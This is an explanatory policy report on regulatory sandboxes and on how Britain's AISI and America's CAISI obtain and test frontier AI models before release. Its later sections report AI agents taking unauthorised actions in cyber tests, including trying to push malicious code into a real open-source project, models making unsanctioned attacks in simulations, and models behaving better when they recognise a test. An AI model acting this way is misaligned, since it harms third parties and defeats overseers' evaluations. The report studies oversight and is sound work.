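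Enforcement relief encourages a company to disclose a violation only if the relief covers that violation. Sandbox relief covers a future test that the company describes in advance. It doesn't help a company that has already broken a rule, so it gives companies much less reason to come forward than the aviation programs do.

### Who gets in

The FCA's sandbox has become harder to enter. The figures in this table come from its *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a response to a freedom-of-information request, and the acceptance rates are calculated from them.

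| Period | Applications | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five cohorts, 2016 to 2019 | 375 | 131 | 35% |
| Sixth and seventh cohorts, 2020 to 2021 | 126 | 35 | 28% |
| After the seventh cohort, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

By the end of 2023 the FCA had received 629 applications and accepted 172. The table doesn't give a running total because its later rows cover financial years. Some applications were still awaiting a decision when the FCA compiled its figures, which could make the recent acceptance rates look too low.

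Applications nearly tripled in the latest year, but the number of places hardly changed. According to the FCA's *Theme 4* report, the most common reasons for refusal were failure to show a need for support (about 59% of refused applications) and insufficient innovation (58%). AI was among the technologies applicants used most.

### America's no-action letters

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) offered stronger protection than the FCA and then withdrew it. In 2017 it gave its first no-action letter to Upstart, a company that used machine learning and information such as borrowers' education to decide who should get a loan. In 2019 it broadened its policy on these letters and added a "compliance assistance sandbox".

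A no-action letter was a promise about what the Bureau itself would do. Sandbox approval gave a company a safe harbour under particular federal laws on lending and electronic payments, provided it followed the terms in good faith. The safe harbour could also defeat a customer's lawsuit under those laws, whereas the FCA's letters don't affect customers' claims.

The Bureau withdrew both policies in 2022, under new leadership. It had concluded that they did too little to encourage innovation that helped consumers, and that they provided too little transparency and outside participation. It also complained that some companies had publicly claimed benefits the Bureau had never given them. For example, it told Payactiv, which lets workers draw their wages before payday, that it was considering ending the company's approval because of statements that wrongly suggested an endorsement. Payactiv then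 asked to give up the approval so that it could change its fees.

Upstart gave up its letter the same year. It wanted to add many new variables to its lending model, and the Bureau would have needed time to review them. Relief that depends on a regulator's understanding of one version of a model is less useful to a company that keeps changing the model, which is a serious limitation for AI.

In January 2025, shortly before a change of administration, the Bureau issued new versions of both policies. Their future therefore depended on officials who hadn't written them. A company deciding what to tell a regulator has to consider that the next leadership may value the program less.

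### Did sandbox companies do better?

Most research on the British sandbox is about funding. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, tracked the capital that British financial technology companies raised from early 2014 to mid-2019. The sandbox had admitted 118 companies in five groups by then. The study compared companies that had entered the sandbox with companies that would enter later. This reduces the risk of crediting the sandbox with the effects of qualities that led the FCA to choose a company.

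Companies raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, in the two years after entering the sandbox, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. The result was almost the same in a second comparison, with companies that never entered but were similar in age, industry and location and had a chief executive of the same gender. In the version published in a finance journal, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) also found that sandbox companies were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

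The gains were largest for small, young companies and came mostly in the first six months after entry, when many tests would still have been running. Companies also attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from abroad, who probably knew less about them. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission acted as a certificate of quality. They also found that companies whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, which they take as a sign that the FCA's advice helped too.

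Hellmann and colleagues disagree about the direct benefit. They matched each sandbox company with a start-up founded in the same industry and year. Sandbox companies had more employees and raised money more often, but they did not improve significantly after entering. They raised capital in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards. This suggests that the FCA picked companies that were already stronger, or that stronger companies applied.

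Hellmann and colleagues also compared early entrants with later ones, as the Cornelli team had, and still found no gain. They think differences in how the two teams accounted for companies' characteristics may explain part of the disagreement. Their main funding comparison included only 38 sandbox companies, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The Cornelli study probably gives the better estimate of the average gain, but its 15% figure is still uncertain.

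The FCA's own evidence is weaker. According to its report *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), 76% of the companies in the first group were still active in the UK about two years later, compared with 57% of the applicants it had rejected. But the FCA had chosen the first group partly because they were ready to test and had enough resources, so they would probably have survived more often anyway. The FCA acknowledges that it is very difficult to show that its support caused better outcomes.

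The same evaluation found that the FCA took about 60% of the usual time to process authorisation applications from insurance brokers and payment companies in the sandbox. The samples were small. The figure also leaves out the weeks of help companies received before applying, so some of the saving may reflect work the FCA had moved to an earlier stage.

### What did companies tell the FCA?

None of these studies measured what companies disclosed to regulators. A company can raise more money, stay in business or obtain patents after entering a sandbox whether it told the regulator everything or hid its worst problem.

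The FCA learned from the tests. Several companies used digital currencies to send money abroad, and the FCA saw that volatile prices and uncertain transfer times limited how well the services worked. It also saw banks refuse accounts to sandbox companies, apparently as a blanket policy towards some kinds of business. Around a third of the companies that tested in the first group significantly changed their business models before a wider launch. But the FCA could observe much of this by watching the tests, and start-ups that were refused bank accounts had good reason to complain anyway. These findings are good evidence that supervised testing teaches a regulator something, but they give little indication of whether the promise of relief made companies reveal what they would otherwise have hidden.

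Fahy's *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation* (2022) comes closer to the question with a case study of the British sandbox. She starts from the problem that authorities often struggle to get high-technology companies to take part in assessing risks at all. Companies must take part before they can be candid, but taking part doesn't guarantee candor.

Upstart's letter from the CFPB is more direct evidence of what a regulator can get in return for relief. Upstart agreed to share data on its lending, including a comparison of its model with a more traditional one. In 2019 the Bureau published results in which Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower. Outsiders would probably not have seen this comparison otherwise. However, the findings favored Upstart, which had done the analysis itself, so they don't show that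 it would have been as forthcoming about a result that made its model look discriminatory.

Researchers could run a better test by comparing companies' final reports with later customer complaints, to see whether companies with no-enforcement letters left out fewer problems than companies without them. If both groups left out equally serious problems, the letters would have done little to make companies more candid.

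### Sponsor, referee and reference

One objection is that a sandbox turns the regulator into a sponsor of the companies it admits. The FCA helps them design their tests, counts their survival and fundraising among its successes, and later has to supervise them. A case officer who has spent months helping get a product to market may be slow to see that it is harming people. The Aduhelm case involved the same danger of a shared outlook, although the FCA deals with many more companies, most of them small.

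*Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* (Brown and Piroska, 2022) argues that the sandbox advances the "riskwashing" of financial technology, disguised as taming its risks, instead of containing the technology. On this view, regulators have accepted the industry's claim that innovation solves social problems, and their supervision helps make the products acceptable. If this is right, better safeguards in individual tests would not be enough, because the FCA would still assume that the product ought to reach the market.

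The FCA can point out that it rejects most applicants, requires them to show how consumers will benefit, and has imposed costly safeguards on some tests. Its legal duty to promote competition may also justify helping new companies challenge large banks. These points show that the FCA exercises judgement, but they don't fully answer Brown and Piroska's criticism. For instance, refusing a product because it isn't innovative enough doesn't protect consumers from one that is both innovative and harmful.

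Admission can also work as an endorsement. The FCA tries to prevent this and counts it against applicants if they ask for an endorsement, but investors and customers can draw their own conclusions. Deloitte's *A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox* (2018), a survey of participants, reports that greater credibility in the market was among companies' main reasons for applying. The Cornelli study's evidence that funding rose soon after entry supports this criticism, though the study presents the rise as a benefit. Investors apparently responded to the FCA's decision to admit a company before they could have learned much from the test.

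If the FCA selects well, its endorsement gives investors useful information about companies they can't easily assess. But it misleads people who take it to mean that the product is safe, because the FCA judges only whether a product is worth testing, before anyone knows how the test will turn out.

Companies outside the sandbox also get less help. The FCA's case officers give admitted companies individual attention, while rejected applicants cannot appeal and may not get detailed feedback. With 14 places for 142 applicants, small differences in how officials judge "genuine innovation" could have large commercial effects.

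Findings by Hellmann and colleagues partly address the concern that a sandbox favors the companies it admits. More start-ups appeared in an industry two to three quarters after a company from that industry entered the sandbox, and more companies outside the sandbox raised money after about a year. Competitors may have learned from the FCA's decisions which products it would allow. The FCA has also turned some of its private advice into general guidance. Even if an industry benefits on average, a particular company can still lose business to a rival that was admitted. Publishing what the regulator learned from each test, without trade secrets, would reduce that rival's advantage.

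### AI in the British and European sandboxes

The Supercharged Sandbox, one of the FCA's two separate schemes for AI, gives companies data sets and computing power to build and test AI products. It received 132 applications for its first round and supported 23 companies. In July 2026 the FCA announced a second group, chosen from 199 applications and focused on areas such as fraud detection and payments by AI agents. According to *FCA reveals details of second Supercharged Sandbox group with support from Anthropic* (Duncan, 2026), the frontier AI developer Anthropic is supporting this round. The FCA doesn't oversee how Anthropic trains its models, but a regulator that relies on a developer's help to run its sandbox has one more reason to stay on good terms with it.

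AI Live Testing is for companies that are ready to use an AI system with customers. The FCA proposed it in 2025 and named the first participants that December, including the banks NatWest and Monzo. It planned to start a second group in April 2026. The FCA and a technical partner help companies work out how to evaluate and monitor their systems. The companies remain responsible for following the rules, so the scheme is closer to supervised advice than to a pause in enforcement.

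The EU's AI Act offers companies clearer protection. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) describes it as the first EU law to require member states to set up sandboxes. Under Article 57, a company agrees on a plan with a national authority and develops or tests its AI system under supervision for a limited time before selling it. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities may not impose administrative fines for breaches of the Act.

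The company remains liable for any damage to other people. Authorities keep their powers to supervise and correct, and can suspend the test if they find a significant risk that can't be adequately reduced. When the test ends, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to help show that its product complies with the Act. Officials who check products must take the report into account favourably. Companies therefore benefit from taking part, but the authority's view also carries some weight in a later compliance review. If the authority had grown too close to the company, its bias could affect that review.

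According to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, companies fear that a sandbox won't protect them from penalties under other laws, such as the EU's rules on medical devices. Article 57 partly addresses this by also ruling out fines under another law if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in supervising the test and gave guidance. A company testing diagnostic software would therefore want the medical device regulator involved from the start, because otherwise it could follow its plan perfectly and still be fined under the device rules.

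The original text of the EU AI Act gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running. In January 2026, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues found few success stories that might reassure companies. The European Commission has proposed an EU-level sandbox, which its AI Office would run from 2028. That office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so this sandbox would be unusually close to the enforcer. In the US, the best-known AI sandbox is in Utah. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios, in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, that the federal government could have learned from it.

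### Why sandboxes suit applications better than frontier models

A sandbox makes a test safe mainly by keeping it small. The FCA can limit the pension start-up to a few hundred customers, have an adviser check every recommendation and require the company to pay for mistakes. A frontier AI developer has no customers to limit while it trains a model. If the model can help someone build a biological weapon, a single misuse could cause more harm than any compensation scheme could cover. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and no exit plan can recall the copies.

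Sandboxes also work best when a product has a definite use, because the regulator can then decide which rules apply, which customers to protect and what counts as success. Lewis and colleagues point out that the most powerful general-purpose models may fall outside European product rules that depend on specific uses. A waiver would be hard to write for a model that could give pension advice, write software and plan laboratory work, and there might be no specific rule to waive.

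The rewards of joining a sandbox would also be different for leading AI developers. Small, young companies gained the most from the FCA's sandbox because investors knew little about them. A leading AI developer doesn't need a regulator's certificate to raise money, and in most places it needs no authorisation to release a model. Enforcement relief would matter to it only where it faced a real risk of punishment, as it might under the EU's or California's rules.

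A sandbox could reveal some problems in frontier models that other tests miss. Suppose a bank uses a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Real customers ask ordinary questions, so a live trial might show how the model behaves when nothing looks like a test. If advisers found more bad recommendations in the trial than the developer's published results showed, the regulator would learn of the problem without relying on the developer to disclose it.

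But the bank would be the sandbox participant, and it might not know why the model behaved differently. It couldn't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and the enforcement relief would protect the bank rather than the developer. The FCA could tell the bank to stop using the model for pension advice while the developer kept selling it to everyone else. To find the cause, officials would need to test the model itself, preferably before release and with the developer's help.

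## How government AI institutes get access to models before release

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test frontier models directly, often before public release. They are the main examples in AI of keeping learning and enforcement in separate institutions, so their record should help show whether developers are open with officials who can neither punish them nor block a release.

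The UK Government decided in 2023 that AISI's tests would not designate any model as safe. It also suggested that AISI could act as a trusted intermediary, since competition law and worries about trade secrets limited what developers could tell each other. AISI therefore had two possible jobs from the start, testing models and hearing what developers already knew. There is far more public evidence about the testing.

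### The agreements

An institute that cannot require developers to hand over a model has to ask them for access. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor within the federal standards agency NIST, signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to advise the companies on safety improvements, in close collaboration with the UK's AISI. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memorandums as not legally binding.

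CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's AI policy. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover research, work in classified environments, and tests before and after release. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, so a developer can't assume that only CAISI's staff will see what it shares.

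NIST's announcements omit the most important terms: how many days CAISI gets before a launch, the conditions under which a developer may hold a model back, and whether CAISI may pass a finding to an agency that can punish the developer. CAISI has no such power itself, but how much that protects developers would depend on the last term.

Britain has published one of its agreements, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. The two sides also exchange technical information, including on emerging security risks and signs that AI progress is accelerating. The 36-month memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. It sets no minimum testing period and doesn't define "priority". It also doesn't limit how shared information may be used, though it leaves room for separate binding agreements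 that might.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI's new agreements. Its *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists the research topics, such as testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, but does not give any terms of access.

### From handover to publication

A publicly released model refuses many dangerous requests, so testers who see only that version can't easily tell whether it lacks a dangerous skill or is refusing to use it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version, which answers requests the public version would refuse, alongside the version the developer plans to release. It also asks for the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on particular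 tasks. According to NIST, CAISI frequently gets models with reduced or missing safeguards.

By 2025 developers were sharing much more than models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor users for dangerous requests. OpenAI also stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both institutes details of how its safeguards worked and of weaknesses it had already documented, along with direct access to the scores from its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful requests and answers.

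A leak of this material could help a competitor or a criminal, so AISI restricts it even among its own staff. Each main developer and each pre-release test has a code name, and only people on a named list can see a given set of information. These precautions make a leak less likely, which lowers C in the disclosure formula.

AISI wants developers to guarantee that they won't log its tests, because a developer that recorded the questions could train its model to answer them. The need to keep the tests secret also limits how much AISI can explain to a developer that disputes a result.

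Testing before a launch is usually rushed, so AISI prepares its methods and a draft report before the model arrives. It described three tiers of tests in 2024, which it called an ideal rather than a finished system:

- Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- If those tests suggest a worrying jump in ability, specialists probe the model by hand for another one to two weeks.
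- The deepest tests take several weeks. They use outside experts and sometimes trials that measure how much the model helps people with a task.

Testing a model that triggered all three tiers could take more than a month. Outside evaluators of frontier models have had from less than a week to more than 20 working days, and sometimes no time at all before release. A developer that allows one week in effect limits the institute to light tests, even if it imposes no other restriction.

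Short tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its publications, includes a 2026 finding that AI agents solved harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A determined attacker might use more computing power than a rushed evaluator could.

The institute then reports privately to the developer, if possible before the launch, and the developer decides what to change. In the best-documented projects, the two sides talk much more often. OpenAI's technical staff met AISI's roughly weekly in mid-2025, and Anthropic kept daily contact with the institutes at critical times. AISI may withhold some findings, since in 2024 it was still working out how to tell developers about those that affect national security.

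The public sees only part of the results. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from two years of tests and shows the direction of progress, but much less about how any one developer responded.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. Outsiders often have no other measure of its work. The total in NIST's announcement appears to include assessments done after release as well as before. It isn't broken down by developer, depth or result, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluations were light tests or month-long investigations.

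### What testers found and what developers changed

In July 2025 CAISI investigated ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the system, but it tested attacks on the version OpenAI had already released. Its specialists found two new security flaws that, combined with a weakness in the AI itself, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time.

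OpenAI fixed the serious flaws within one business day of hearing about them, although it had no fine to fear from CAISI. CAISI's staff at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, and realised their importance only after more analysis. A shorter test might have ended with the wrong conclusion. The product was already on sale when they found the full attack, so early access didn't prevent users from being exposed.

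AISI had longer to work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI's testers looked for ways around prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, the company changed its software, corrected its policy enforcement and retrained some of its monitoring systems. AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger during the project.

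The institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers that year, on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic fixed some of them individually. One revealed a more general fault, and the company restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack.

These are real improvements, but most of the evidence for them comes from companies describing their own conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day, and NIST and the AI Security Institute then referred readers to those posts. Everyone involved had reason to present the work as a success. Neither company mentions a finding it decided not to act on or a launch it delayed.

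Developers also have little reason to hide weaknesses of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop criminals from misusing their products, and they could keep selling those products while fixing the faults. In the disclosure formula, the institutes offered valuable help (B) and the companies lost little from delay (C). A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would strain the relationship much more.

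In 2026, AISI tested how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, giving them internet access and turning off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in all. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A person rejected the code, and AISI found no harm outside the test.

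Anthropic accepted that its model's behaviour had contributed to the incident, along with failures in security controls. It tightened containment and monitoring, and paused some outside cyber evaluations. AISI also changed the security of its own testing. Anthropic later reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs for its next model, Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic was reviewing other incidents at the same time, so AISI can't be credited with all of that improvement. Anthropic also cautions that the simulation doesn't predict behaviour in the real world.

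This finding led to better precautions but also, at least for a while, to less testing. The pause was sensible because tests had reached real people and organisations. But a developer could use a similar incident as a pretext to shut out a tester whose results it disliked, and an institute without powers couldn't object effectively.

AISI also cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release in September 2026. On 28 September it published an evaluation in which the model made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The attacks all took place in simulations and targeted software that others rely on. If AISI's staff knew this before the launch, they could have warned OpenAI and other officials, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

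### Which models the institutes got

Press reports in 2024, early in the scheme, said that most leading developers had not yet given AISI access to their models before release. Those reports were out of date within about a year. Google DeepMind was an early partner and had worked with the institute since it opened in November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). AISI announced in February 2024 that pre-release testing had begun.

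In April 2024, AISI and the American institute agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. By May, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, so it could offer developers more than before. The American institute signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic in August, and the two institutes jointly evaluated models from both companies before the end of the year.

AISI then moved beyond checking finished products, and in 2025 it tested an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it described tests of whether pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage AI safety research if a company used them for it. This matters before release because developers use models internally before they sell them.

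The progress stopped on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners without giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Given the reports from 2024, that can be true only of the period since such tests became normal. The British government replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before.

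Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites a senior US official who told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems first. The official said US testing first had been the policy for every new frontier model.

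The White House's request is a better explanation than the suspicion that Anthropic was avoiding an awkward tester, even though Mythos 5.1 came out only weeks after AISI had reported the unauthorised actions by its predecessor. Anthropic wrote at the time that it was working with the US government to widen access to foreign partners. But the request doesn't fully explain the decision because, as Ticong points out, Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected American organisations after a US government review, and AISI was still able to test it. Anthropic had not publicly explained the difference when the news broke.

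On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its access to new models before release. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan had lobbied for this and said Britain had worked closely with the US to get it. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

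AISI therefore doesn't control its own access to models. A foreign government can ask a developer to wait, and even when no government interferes, the developer can choose the model, the timing and the depth of access. AISI asked in 2024 for access deep enough to fine-tune models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions fine-tuning in its long list of what it provided in 2025. Developers may also supply an earlier version of a model instead of the one they will release. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier versions to gain time, though it acknowledges that nobody has settled how similar the two versions must be.

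The institutes have the most freedom with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of the open-weight model Kimi K3. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models, which the institutes need permission to examine before release.

### Why developers let the institutes in

AISI and its American counterpart had no enforcement powers in early 2024, when their access to unreleased models was patchy, and still had none in September 2026, when AISI lost access to a model. Because their lack of enforcement powers didn't change, it can't explain why access rose and then fell. The rise therefore gives little support to the candour prediction, though the lack of enforcement powers may still have been necessary for it.

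OpenAI and Anthropic signed their American agreements voluntarily, but under some threat of stricter rules. Regulators were scrutinising the industry, and according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024), California's legislators were due to vote as soon as that week on a bill to regulate AI broadly. A company can argue more strongly against new legal duties if it can point to voluntary tests. NIST also presented the agreements as building on President Biden's executive order on AI and on promises that leading developers had made to the White House.

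The institutes also offer knowledge that developers can't buy. Officials know things about hostile states, weapons and cyberattacks that private testers don't, and CAISI can test models in classified settings. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis among governments' strengths, and OpenAI describes their technical and national security expertise as critical to the improvements. This knowledge is a large B in the formula, and it would attract developers even if the institutes had some power to punish them. Drug companies talk to their future reviewers for a similar reason.

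Developers may want approval as well as advice. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents testing as essential to building "trust and confidence" in advanced AI. AISI doesn't certify models, but a customer who reads that government specialists have tested one may assume it passed. Investors similarly treated admission to the British financial sandbox as a mark of quality.

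OpenAI has a further interest in CAISI's success. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a single national safety regime in which the federal government leads testing of the most advanced models, and for a stronger CAISI to do that testing. A developer that would rather deal with one federal tester than with many states has reason to help that tester look capable.

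Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1 in 2026 is useful evidence because AISI's powers had not changed. If fear of punishment were the main obstacle, Anthropic would have had no more reason to withhold this model than earlier ones. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can't fine AI developers for unsafe models either, yet it needed months of talks to get Mythos 5 and still had no access to 5.1 when it began testing in September. Lacking the power to punish developers is therefore not enough to get an institute access. Some critics draw the opposite lesson from the candour prediction and want governments to make testing compulsory.

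Separation probably had more effect on the depth of access than on whether developers gave any. Anthropic gave the institutes a list of known weaknesses. This is a guess, but a company's lawyers would be nervous about giving such a list to an agency that could fine it for those weaknesses. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions the institutes' lack of powers when it explains why the work succeeded, though both emphasise that it was voluntary. A better test would compare what one developer gives AISI with what it gives an agency that can fine it, for the same model at the same time.

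### Access without disclosure

Access to a model is easy to confuse with disclosure of the developer's own findings, because institutes often get both at the same time. Access lets an institute's staff look for risks that the developer may have missed, but they may still know nothing about the risks the developer has already found.

| What a developer provides | What the institute gains | Access or disclosure |
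|---|---|---|
| A model without safeguards | A chance to measure what the model can do | Access |
| Safeguard designs and live classifier scores | A better idea of where to look for weaknesses | Mostly access |
| Weaknesses the developer has documented | Knowledge of problems before testing starts | Disclosure |
| Results of the developer's own tests | A way to check both sides' findings | Disclosure |

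Most of what the institutes have publicised is their access to models, not what developers have disclosed to them. For example, CAISI discovered the problem that led to the fixes to ChatGPT Agent, so the fixes are evidence that OpenAI responds to bad news, but not that it volunteers it. Anthropic's documented weaknesses are the clearest case of disclosure. AISI has also asked developers for their internal test results, and Google DeepMind has promised in its memorandum to exchange information about emerging risks. But the memorandum doesn't require the company to reveal any particular finding, and outsiders can't see what it has shared.

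The developer described earlier, whose model behaves better when it recognises a test, could give AISI a helpful-only version, several weeks to test it and every technical document the institute requested, without mentioning its own experiments on this behaviour. AISI's tests might then produce reassuring results, as the developer's did, because the model recognised them as tests. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a member of staff, despite precautions against this. A model that can work this out can probably also recognise that it is being tested.

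Deep access makes this kind of problem easier to find. Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or compare its behaviour in realistic and artificial settings. AISI has also studied ten methods for detecting whether a model is deliberately underperforming. This work takes time that the institute may not have before a launch, but the developer could point testers to the right experiment on the first day with a single sentence.

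Giving access also changes the developer's incentive to disclose, because it raises p in the formula. In the earlier example, raising p from 5% to 50% was enough to make a developer disclose despite a delayed launch, but that example assumed a large penalty for silence, which an institute can't impose. If the developer risks only embarrassment, and that would cost it $4 million if testers found something it hadn't disclosed, the same rise in p adds just $1.8 million to the expected cost of silence. That is less than the cost of even a short delay to a major launch.

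That calculation also assumes that access makes testers much more likely to discover a risk, which is true of only some risks. A developer gains little by hiding a flaw that competent testers will find in their first week, so it might as well tell them. It has much less reason to mention a problem they are likely to miss, such as a model's ability to recognise their tests.

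## How companies and governments can influence an AI testing institute

The best-documented influence on AISI and CAISI so far has come from governments. White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews, and a White House request probably prevented AISI from testing one model before release. An institute that relies on developers for access also has a reason to go easy on them, but no public evidence shows that a developer has made either institute change a result.

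Such evidence would be hard to find, because both institutes report privately to developers and outsiders would rarely see a softened draft. Influence can also affect the finding itself, its publication, or the decisions that follow. Suppose CAISI's staff find that a model behaves better when it detects a test. The developer might persuade them that the effect is too small to mention. Officials might accept the finding but keep it from the public. Or they might read an accurate report and ignore it when deciding what to do. A company or politician may have an opportunity to do any of these things and never use it, and a new job or a private meeting can look bad without having had any effect.

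### Does criticism cost an institute its access?

Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily, so they can retaliate against it for a critical report without breaking an agreement. They could send the next model late, allow three days of testing instead of three weeks, or withhold the version without safeguards. Institute staff who expect this may tone down a report before anyone asks them to.

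Weeks after AISI reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a test by AISI. This is the closest thing to a documented case of a company retaliating against a testing institute, but the White House had asked developers to let American officials test new models first, which better explains the decision.

AISI has also published results that developers would not have welcomed. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Two weeks later, the British government announced that AISI would keep its early access to new models, including OpenAI's. This is fairly good evidence that one critical report doesn't end the relationship. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would have done on its own, because by then access had become a matter for the two governments.

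CAISI's critical reports are limited evidence of its independence from American developers. In a June 2026 letter to the White House, the Republican senator Budd (2026) praised its published work on security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI did not risk losing access by criticizing them. An equally blunt report on a company that gives CAISI unreleased models would be stronger evidence.

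Researchers could compare the institutes' reports on open-weight models with those on closed models of similar ability. If the reports described the closed models' weaknesses more vaguely, this might be because the institutes depend on companies for access or because confidentiality agreements limit what they can publish. Researchers would need to see the agreements' terms to tell these explanations apart.

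### People who move between government and developers

Rishi Sunak launched AISI as Britain's prime minister in November 2023. In October 2025 he became an adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted former ministers' jobs, considered it a reasonable concern that people could think the Anthropic role gave the company unfair access and influence within government. It let him take the job on several conditions, one of which barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic until July 2026, two years after he left office. Sunak had told the committee he would advise on global economic and geopolitical trends, not on British policy.

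Matt Clifford, an investor who advised the British government on AI and helped set up AISI, has also moved to Anthropic. He resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research.

Sunak and Clifford both know the officials who will decide AISI's budget and whether it gets legal powers, and could tell Anthropic how to approach them. That is an opportunity for influence, but there is no public evidence that either has changed an AISI test, report or decision. The committee was concerned about how Sunak's appointment might look. Clifford's resignation ended the conflict between his two roles, although he still has his knowledge and contacts.

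Officials still in their jobs might also be affected, though less visibly. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it, but von Knebel's mixed evidence from other regulators suggests that toughness can also make someone attractive to hire.

The main argument for allowing such moves is that the institutes need people who have built frontier models. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone with that background can guess which experiments a developer has probably run, and may notice when it shares only the reassuring results. An institute that refused to hire from the companies would avoid one route to capture, but it would depend more on what they chose to tell it, which is another route.

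A testing institute can struggle to keep a director who has worked at an AI developer. In April 2026, the government chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI and forced him out within days, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Whatever the reason, CAISI lost his firsthand knowledge of how a developer works. His successor resigned after a few months.

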